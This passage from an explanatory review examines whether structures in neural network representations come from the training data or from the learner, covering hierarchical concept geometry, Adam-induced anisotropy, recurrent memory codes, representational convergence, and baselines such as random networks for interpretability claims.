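"Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart in the hierarchy, and "bird" and "tree" are four. Exchanging the plant and animal branches leaves all distances unchanged, so the eigenvectors can be chosen to have either equal or opposite values on corresponding items in the two branches. The same is true of exchanging "bird" and "fish".

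The largest eigenvalue of this 7-by-7 matrix is 3.47, and its eigenvector has the same sign for every word. The eigenvector for the next eigenvalue, 2.71, separates plants from animals. The next two eigenvalues are both 1.80, and their eigenvectors separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. Nava and Wyart prove that broader splits come first in any tree where every word above the bottom has two branches of equal depth. The matrix that determines the strength of a split in a short subtree is a corner of the matrix for a taller subtree, so the smaller matrix's largest eigenvalue cannot be greater than the larger one's.

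These modes resemble those of Saxe and colleagues, but they come from co-occurrences instead of lists of properties. Neither theory needs a network designed for hierarchies.

To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 trees per root word from WordNet, each with three levels of branching. In both word embeddings and Gemma 2B's token vectors, the leading eigenvectors matched the theory much better than they did after shuffling. The results were similar without whitening, so whitening does not produce this pattern.

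Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' test on vectors calculated directly from the exponential function, again with 70% of the words for each concept. Even without noise, the steps from parent to child were nearly, but not exactly, at right angles to the parent. So co-occurrences that fade with distance are enough to produce the result that the chance argument could not explain.

This is good evidence that a language model could inherit its hierarchy from text. Nava and Wyart also conclude that the organization is not driven by its usefulness to the model. The comparison does not establish this, because it shows only that co-occurrences are sufficient to produce the organization. Next-token prediction could favor the same geometry for other reasons, and the researchers did not train a language model on text with an altered hierarchy. They also left out words with more than one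 meaning among their candidates, and the representations of such words depend on context.

Both studies of Gemma concern the vectors the model uses to score its next token, not its internal activations. In the preprint *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) point out that Park and colleagues' method cannot handle names of several tokens, such as Babe Ruth in the category of baseball players, so they examine intermediate layers. There, as Nava and Wyart report, a linear map can predict the representation of a broader concept from that of a narrower one. Earlier researchers found the same in word embeddings trained only on co-occurrences.

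## Experiments that keep the data and change the learner

The batch-size experiments on weight spectra kept the data fixed and changed one training setting. Other experiments have changed the optimizer, the activation function or the architecture.

### The optimizer and the crowding of token vectors

In many language models, the token vectors lie in a narrow cone away from the origin, so even unrelated words have vectors that point in similar directions. Most of this effect, called anisotropy, comes from a shift that all the vectors share. Subtracting the mean vector leaves differences that are spread almost equally over all directions.

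An earlier explanation of the shift relied on token frequency. Suppose the model represents a context by the vector h and gives token i the probability p_i. With cross-entropy, a step of gradient descent moves the correct token's vector toward h, in proportion to 1 minus its probability. It moves every other token's vector away from h, in proportion to p_i. A rare token is hardly ever the correct one, so nearly every step moves its vector away from the current context vector. If the context vectors share a component, the rare tokens' vectors all drift in the opposite direction.

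*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that this explanation is incomplete. Suppose the correct token has probability 0.7 and two others have 0.2 and 0.1. The three tokens' vectors move in proportion to 0.3h, −0.2h and −0.1h, which add up to zero. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the movements always cancel, and ordinary gradient descent leaves the mean vector where it started.

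Adam upsets this balance because it divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of that parameter's squared gradients. In the models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured, this average was roughly proportional to token frequency for each token's parameters (R² = 0.85). A token that is 100 times rarer therefore takes steps ten times as long for the same gradient. If the correct token in the example is 100 times as common as each of the others, the three movements become proportional to 0.3h, −2h and −1h, so they no longer cancel and the mean moves away from h.

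To test this, the researchers changed only how Adam treats the token vectors. Their version, Coupled Adam, replaces the separate averages with one average over the whole vocabulary. They trained models with 125 to 760 million parameters on 5 to 20 billion tokens of web text, three times with each optimizer. To measure the shift, they divided the length of the mean vector by the average length of the token vectors. This ratio is 0 if the vectors are centered on the origin and 1 if they are all identical. It was between 0.63 and 0.82 with standard Adam and at most 0.03 with Coupled Adam.

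For the smallest model and the most text, the shift fell from 0.82 to 0.03. The correlation between the similarity of word vectors and similarity in meaning rose from 0.05 to 0.57. The test loss changed much less, from 3.03 to 2.97. When the researchers trained the token vectors by gradient descent with momentum instead, the shift was 0.02.

Changing the optimizer reversed the relation between a token's frequency and the length of its vector. When the same model was trained on the same text, the correlation between them was −0.66 with standard Adam and 0.77 with Coupled Adam.

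The crowding requires both Adam's separate step sizes and unequal token frequencies. Experiments support the first requirement, and the second follows from the derivation. If all tokens were equally common, their average squared gradients would be about equal, and the movements would cancel again. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained their models on ordinary web text, so they did not test the second requirement by equalizing the frequencies. By the definitions used here, the crowding is created, because it changes with the learner and the text contains no cone, but it still depends on the token frequencies in the text.

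Coupled Adam was less effective in larger models. In a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens, the shift fell only from 0.41 to 0.14. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect the remaining shift comes from using the same vectors for input and output, but they did not test this.

Other regularities are less sensitive to the optimizer. *Representation Biases* (2026) reports that networks tend to represent some features more strongly than others depending on how complex the features are. This tendency generally persists with different optimizers and with weight decay.

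### The activation function and the geometry of the task

A network's activation function, such as ReLU or tanh, can determine whether its representation resembles the inputs or the targets. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of points into two classes. The cluster centers were random, so clusters in the same class were no more alike than clusters in different classes.

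Both kinds of network learned the classes. In the tanh networks, clusters in the same class moved close together, and any other grouping of the four clusters became harder to decode from the hidden layer. In the ReLU networks, the other groupings became easier to decode, and the hidden layer kept more of the inputs' arrangement.

The difference comes from how each function affects the gradient. An input x changes a neuron's weights w by an amount proportional to the slope of the activation function at w·x. Suppose a neuron has to respond to two clusters in the same class, and w·x is 2 for the first and −0.5 for the second. The ReLU has slope 1 at 2 and slope 0 at −0.5, so only the first cluster changes the weights, and the neuron specializes in it. Tanh levels off at both ends, so its slope is 0.07 at 2 but 0.79 at −0.5. The second cluster therefore has about 11 times as much influence on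 the weights as the first, which evens out the neuron's responses.

Alleman and colleagues tested whether the leveling off was responsible by capping the ReLU at 1, which makes it flat at both ends, like tanh. Networks with the capped ReLU behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting the ReLU to make it straight around zero, as tanh nearly is, had only a modest effect.

The data still limit what the activation function can do. If the four clusters lie at the corners of a square and opposite corners belong to the same class, neither tanh nor ReLU networks can reproduce the geometry of the classes in one hidden layer. As the researchers moved the classes apart, the tanh networks switched to the geometry of the classes after a small separation, while the ReLU networks changed gradually and always kept clear traces of the inputs. Noise in the training inputs made the tanh networks keep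 more of the input geometry.

The contrast between tanh and ReLU varied in size but also appeared in networks with five or ten hidden layers and in image-recognition networks, including ResNet-18. It is compatible with the theorem of Wang, Johnston and Fusi, in which both activation functions lead to parallel directions for the labels, because that theorem describes the minimum of a loss with a penalty on large weights, whereas Alleman and colleagues followed gradient descent from random weights. The activation function may therefore matter mainly because it affects which solution training reaches.

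### Recurrent networks that store position as magnitude

Architecture may affect the exponents of weight spectra, but differences between fitted exponents are hard to interpret. An experiment with recurrent networks gives clearer evidence that architecture affects whether a representation is linear. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine symbols, chosen at random from 30, and then repeat them in order. A GRU keeps one vector as its memory and uses gates to control how much each new symbol changes it.

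The researchers trained networks with 48 to 1,024 dimensions on the same kind of data. The smallest network repeated 95% of the sequences perfectly, and those with 128 or more dimensions repeated nearly all of them.

If the memory is linear, each position in the sequence should have its own set of directions. Copying another sequence's memory along the third position's directions, for example, should then replace the third symbol with the one from that sequence. Csordás and colleagues searched for such directions and tested whether the network then produced the altered sequence. They also tested for directions that store pairs of neighboring symbols, and for a code based on magnitude. The table gives the share of successful edits.

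| Dimensions | Separate directions for each position | Separate directions for each pair | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the magnitude code, a symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs, and the length of its vector shows its position. Suppose the symbols B, D and A have vectors b, d and a, and each position has a tenth of the weight of the one before. The memory after reading B, D, A is

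b + 0.1d + 0.01a.

The largest term is b, so the network outputs B. It then receives B as its next input and removes b from the memory, which leaves 0.1d as the largest term. Repeating this gives D and then A. Csordás and colleagues compare the code to an onion, because the network can reach each layer only after removing the one outside it. Even nonlinear probes failed to read the whole sequence from the memory at once.

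A small network may use the magnitude code because this code requires only 30 directions. Giving each of 30 symbols a separate direction in each of nine positions would require 270, many more than can be at right angles in 64 dimensions.

The learned representation depends on more than the network's size. When small networks did not receive their own previous output as input, they could not remove one layer at a time, and they learned linear codes instead. Linearity therefore cannot be a property of the data alone, because the same kind of sequences can lead to a linear or nonlinear representation, depending on the network's size and how it produces its output.

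The networks that Csordás and colleagues found to rely only on magnitude were small GRUs trained on one artificial task, and the researchers note that the code suits only sequences recalled in a fixed order. The experiment therefore does not show that nonlinear codes are common in language models. The magnitude edits also worked in the large networks, so the two kinds of code are not completely separate. The researchers suggest that large language models might also need to compress their representations, since these models have many more features than dimensions, but they did not test this.

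### Vision models compared with the human brain

In some comparisons, the training data matter more than the learner. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) compared 224 vision models by how well their activations predicted activity in the human visual system. They chose the models so they could compare groups that differed mainly in architecture, objective or training images.

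The training images made the largest and most consistent difference to how well the models predicted brain activity. Architecture and objective made little difference when the other factors were held constant. In the study's preprint, *Large scale benchmarking of diverse artificial vision models*, convolutional networks and transformers did about equally well, and so did models trained only on images and models trained to match images with text.

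This supports the view that data shape representations more than the learner does, but only for the properties that brain prediction measures. Conwell and colleagues found that many models predicted the brain equally well even though their representations clearly differed, and they suggest the standard methods may be too flexible. A common method predicts each brain response from a weighted sum of the model's activations. If one model's representation is a stretched version of another's, suitable weights can largely undo the stretching, so two models with different eigenspectra may get nearly the same score.

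*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) may help explain why networks with different representations get similar scores in brain comparisons. Chen and Bonner examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. Some dimensions recurred across the networks, and these were the most similar to human brain activity. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. Brain comparisons may therefore mainly reflect what networks have in common and largely miss the dimensions that depend on the learner.

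### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose more broadly that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on the same statistical model of the world, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are shadows of the same hidden reality. This is a version of inheritance in which the regularities come from the process that generates the data.

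To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues take an input and find the k other inputs with the closest representations in each network. The score for that input is the fraction of these neighbors that the two networks have in common. If k is 10 and they have three neighbors in common, the score is 0.3.

Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were more similar to one another. Vision models were also compared with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more the captions it represented similarly matched the images that a vision model represented similarly. Vision models trained to match images with text were especially similar to language models. This similarity fell after further training to classify images, so the objective or the new training data affected it.

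The proposed causes of convergence involve both the data and the learner. More data and more tasks leave fewer representations that work for all of them. Larger networks can represent more functions, so the best one is more likely to be among them. The preprint *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) also lists gradient descent's tendency toward simple representations. Even if convergence is real, this implicit bias may be partly responsible.

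### How much of the similarity remains after calibration

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons unrelated to learning that similarity scores can rise with network size. First, some measures give wider networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. Second, researchers often report the highest score over all pairs of layers. Deeper networks have more pairs, so their highest score is likely to be larger by chance. Two networks with 10 layers each have 100 pairs, while two with 50 layers each have 2,500.

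To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues compared each score with scores obtained after shuffling the inputs so that the two networks' representations no longer corresponded. With this correction, the rise with network size largely disappeared for measures of overall geometry but remained for the share of common neighbors. According to the preprint *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger networks increasingly agreed on which inputs were neighbors, but not on the distances between those neighbors. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which only local neighborhoods converge.

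That conclusion is disputed. In the October preprint *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that calibrating the highest score over many layers can itself remove a trend in overall geometry. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

We can infer little about eigenspectra from agreement on neighbors, because two networks could agree on neighbors and still have different exponents. Suppose one network places four inputs on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and another places them at 0, 1, 10 and 100. Each input has the same nearest neighbor in both networks, but the distances are very different.

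### Signal, noise and sample size

If networks learn similar representations because they find the same structure in their data, their representations should be more similar when that structure is easier to detect. Umar and Laio tested this by training identical networks on separate samples from the same source (*Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, preprint, May 2026).

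They first analyzed a two-layer linear network that learns a linear rule from noisy examples. Let α be the number of examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and SNR the ratio of the variance of the rule's weights to that of the noise. After training from small initial weights, the correlation between the patterns that two such networks have learned is

ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1,

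ρ = α·SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1.

With 200 input dimensions and an SNR of 5, the correlation is 0.42 for 140 examples, 0 for 200 and 0.83 for 400. More data can therefore make the networks less alike. At 200 examples, each network has just enough freedom to fit its sample exactly, including the noise. Fitting the noise takes very large weights along input directions with little variance, and these weights differ between the networks because the noise differs between the samples. With many more examples, the noise averages out.

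Networks with a ReLU also agreed least near the point where they could only just fit their training data, though their agreement did not fall to zero. Umar and Laio found the same pattern when they trained pairs of image-recognition networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10. Randomizing some of the labels made the networks less similar. But both networks in a pair started from the same random weights, which may explain some of their agreement.

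Here the learner stayed the same, so the quality and amount of data caused the changes in agreement. In the linear case with more examples than dimensions, networks trained at different noise levels agreed to different degrees even though they had the same test error. The pattern that Huh and colleagues found, in which better models are more alike, therefore does not always hold.

### Why convergence does not identify the cause

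Many large language models are transformers trained with Adam or a close variant to predict the next token in overlapping collections of web text. They could therefore converge on similar representations because of the text, the learner or both.

Researchers who compared only models trained with standard Adam might have mistaken the crowding of token vectors for a property of language.

Comparing vision models with language models removes some of the overlap, because pixels and words are different data. But the comparison uses captions that people wrote for the images, and the models may still have similar architectures and optimizers. The preprint *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the models and their capacity are unlikely to explain the similarity completely, because every measured representation also depends on the test inputs. Two networks may give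 an image the same neighbors partly because some test images are nearly identical.

Convergence also does not show that the common representation describes reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a preprint that draws on the philosophy of mind, argues that the similarity may partly reflect spurious correlations.

A more informative experiment would train several learners on each of several datasets and compare every pair of networks, to test whether networks are more similar when they share a dataset or when they share a learner. It would need to measure spectra and directions separately from neighborhoods, because the data could determine which inputs are neighbors while the learner determines how far apart they are.

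## Structure found in untrained networks and random data

An experiment that trains several learners on several datasets can still mislead if the pattern it measures does not depend on training. A network with random weights may pass on the structure of its inputs, or its architecture may produce a power-law spectrum that the inputs lack. The measurement method may also produce the same pattern from random numbers.

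### Why random features keep their inputs' exponent

A layer of random features multiplies its inputs by random weights and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the results. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* proves that, up to logarithmic corrections, the spectrum of these features has the same rank exponent α as the spectrum of the inputs, provided that the function is a polynomial, the inputs are Gaussian, and α is above 1.

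The reason is easiest to see without the nonlinear function. Each input direction has its own list of d random weights, one per feature. For any set of far fewer than d directions, these lists are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so the layer stretches all these directions by about the same factor. In the proof, the factor varies by at most 50%, which affects the constant in the power law but not the exponent. The remaining directions have too little variance to matter.

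Now suppose the layer squares each weighted sum. The square contains products of two input coordinates, and the product of coordinates i and k has a variance roughly proportional to (i·k)^(−α). There are 246 pairs with i·k up to 100, and 3,550 with i·k up to 1,000. The variance therefore falls by a factor of 10^α while the rank rises by a factor of 14.4, which gives a local exponent of about 0.86α. The number of pairs with i·k up to X grows as X·ln X, so the local exponent slowly approaches α at higher ranks. For a polynomial of degree p, the j-th eigenvalue is of the order of

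(ln^(p−1)(j + 1) / j)^α.

The correction is large enough to affect measurements. With α = 1.31, fits over ranks 11 to 200 gave exponents of only 1.06 to 1.17 for one quadratic and two cubic functions. The untrained ResNet-20 described earlier also had slightly flatter spectra than its input images, but the gap is small enough that the network could have inherited its spectra from the images.

The proof does not cover the ReLU, but simulations suggest the ReLU behaves similarly. Replacing the CIFAR-10 images with random Gaussian data of the same covariance changed the spectrum of random ReLU features by only a few percent. The spectrum therefore depends almost entirely on the covariance of the images.

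*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) presents an earlier random feature model in which the power-law tail ends at a rank set by the number of features or the number of data points, whichever is smaller, and not by the inputs themselves.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A random network can also pass on structure from its input that looks meaningful. Interpretability researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The researchers hope that each direction, or feature, corresponds to a concept.

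Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with their original random initializations and with copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Some copies kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, so that "dog" had a different embedding each time.

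To score a feature, a language model read texts in which the feature was active and described the feature. It then used the description to judge whether marks in other texts correctly showed where the feature was active. The score is the probability of rating a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance. In the largest model, scores for trained and random weights overlapped at the layers tested, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest model, scores were lower for random weights than for trained ones.

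Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that text is already sparse, since each passage involves only a few of all possible concepts, and random weights preserve this sparsity. Suppose an activation vector is Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z lists the features' strengths, most of them zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves the same few features active. The second is that random networks make their outputs sparser. When the researchers passed unstructured Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network, autoencoders could represent the outputs almost as sparsely as they represented outputs from sparse inputs.

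The paper leaves open which explanation matters more. The control suggests that sparsity alone is not enough for a high interpretability score, because each token also needs a consistent embedding. With consistent embeddings, a random network can produce features that respond to particular tokens.

Features in randomized models can be easy to describe without being abstract. In one fully randomized model, a feature in layer 20 responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. To measure specificity, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens, which is zero if the feature responds to only one token. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, and some features responded to many different tokens but still had accurate descriptions. In random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

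Entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness, since it was consistently high in the noise control, where the features had no clear meaning. But it shows a difference that average interpretability scores do not. Earlier studies also found differences between trained and random networks, in one-layer language models and in transformers trained on chess games. Training is therefore unnecessary for features that a language model can describe, but seems necessary for features that respond to a concept across many different words.

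### A power law from the activation function

An architecture can produce a power law even when the inputs vary equally in every direction. In *Spectral Analysis of the Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Residual Networks*, Belfer, Geifman and colleagues (2021) consider inputs that are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, so their covariance has a flat spectrum. They analyze the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly small weight changes affect a network's outputs for two inputs. This kernel describes how extremely wide networks learn in the lazy regime.

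The kernel's eigenfunctions are waves on the sphere. For ReLU networks with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, Belfer and colleagues prove that the eigenvalue of a wave with frequency k falls as k^(−d). Earlier researchers had found the same rate for networks without skip connections.

The power law comes from the corner in the ReLU, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. On the sphere, the kernel depends only on the cosine u between two inputs. If it were a perfectly smooth function of u, its eigenvalues would fall faster than any power of k. But two inputs a small angle apart lie on opposite sides of the corner for some neurons, and the number of such neurons grows in proportion to the angle. As a result, when u = 1 − t and t is small, the kernel contains a term proportional to t^(1/2). A term t^ν, where ν is not a whole number, generally makes the eigenvalues fall as

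k^(−d − 2ν + 1),

which is k^(−d) for ν = ½. The variance of a random ReLU layer's activations follows the same formula with ν = 3/2. It therefore falls as k^(−d−2) over the even frequencies, while without biases the odd frequencies above 1 have no variance at all.

Many waves share each frequency, so an eigenvalue's rank differs from its frequency. The number of waves up to frequency k grows as k^(d−1), so the kernel's rank exponent is d/(d − 1), which is 1.5 for d = 3 and about 1.01 for d = 100. The second value is close to the exponent of 1 reported for visual cortex, but a typical plot for d = 100 would show a staircase instead of a power law, because the first 5,150 eigenvalues take only three different values.

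This power law counts as created under the definitions used here, because the input covariance has no power law and a smooth enough kernel would remove it. It does not count as strictly created, because its exponent depends on the dimension of the data. The result does not contradict the theorem on random features, which does not apply to inputs with a flat spectrum.

### Near-right angles by chance

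Some patterns require neither a network nor structured data. Since the average squared cosine between two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, as in the analysis of superposition, the typical cosine in 4,096 dimensions, the width of the language model Llama 3 8B, is

1/√4,096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016,

or an angle of about 89 degrees. Among 100,000 random directions there are five billion pairs, and on average fewer than one of them would have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1. Right angles between concept vectors are therefore weak evidence of organization, as the objection to hierarchical orthogonality illustrates.

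The figure of 0.016 assumes that all directions are equally likely. If the variance along the kth principal direction is instead proportional to 1/k, over 4,096 dimensions, random vectors mostly lie along the leading directions, and their typical cosine is about 0.14. A cosine of 0.1 between two concepts would then be ordinary, though it would be remarkable if all directions were equally likely. Random vectors used for comparison should therefore have the same covariance as the real ones.

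### Patterns from the measuring tool

A sparse autoencoder has so many features that some may match a concept by chance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They kept Gemma 2 2B's trained weights and made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, the autoencoder's 73,728 feature directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

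With the looser constraint, one common kind of autoencoder averaged 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 after full training. It did about as well as the fully trained version at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language spoken there.

The looser constraint leaves considerable room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component three quarters as long as the random one. When the directions could not move at all, the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. In another kind of autoencoder, the share of the activations' variance it could reproduce fell from 85% to 58%. The scores therefore reflect some learning, but a high interpretability score does not show that the autoencoder has found the network's own features.

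Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features occurring far more often than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. So if a researcher finds clear directions only for common concepts, the cause may be the autoencoder rather than the network.

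Running many tests can also produce correlations by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, is named after a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of tests, found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The paper repeats the exercise with a randomly initialized copy of the language model BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some principal components of the activations correlated with whether a review was positive. At the usual 5% significance level, 1,000 tests of unrelated components would produce about 50 such correlations by chance.

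A correction for multiple tests would probably remove these correlations, but it would not remove real patterns that a random network passes on from its inputs, such as which words a sentence contains. Detecting those patterns requires comparing the trained network with an untrained one.

### Which baselines a claim needs

Each baseline removes one possible source of a pattern. If the pattern remains, it does not require that source.

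| Baseline | What it removes |
|---|---|
| The same architecture with random weights | Training |
| Random noise as input | Structure in the inputs |
| A network trained on shuffled data | The statistic that shuffling destroys |
| Random concepts with the same number of words | The meaning of the concepts |
| Random vectors with the same covariance | Everything except unequal variance |

To show that a network inherited a structure from a statistic of its data, researchers need to train a network on data that lack that statistic. For example, networks may arrange the months in a circle because of how often words occur near each other. Shuffling all the words in a corpus destroys these co-occurrences but keeps word frequencies, so a network trained on the shuffled corpus should not form the circle. The circle should survive if words are shuffled only within short windows, which keeps most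 of the co-occurrences. Researchers also need to test random concepts, in case the method would find a similar shape in any twelve words.

To show that training created a pattern, researchers need to find that the pattern is absent or much weaker in an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends comparisons with partly trained networks and with networks in which only one block has random weights, which can help show when and where the pattern forms. If the untrained network already has the pattern, feeding it noise can help show whether the pattern comes from the data or the architecture.

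Learning can change the spectrum even when its exponent is the same before and after training. In the linear model of Nakamuta and Teramae, for example, the exponent can rise during training and then return to its starting value. A researcher who measured only the untrained and fully trained networks would miss this change.
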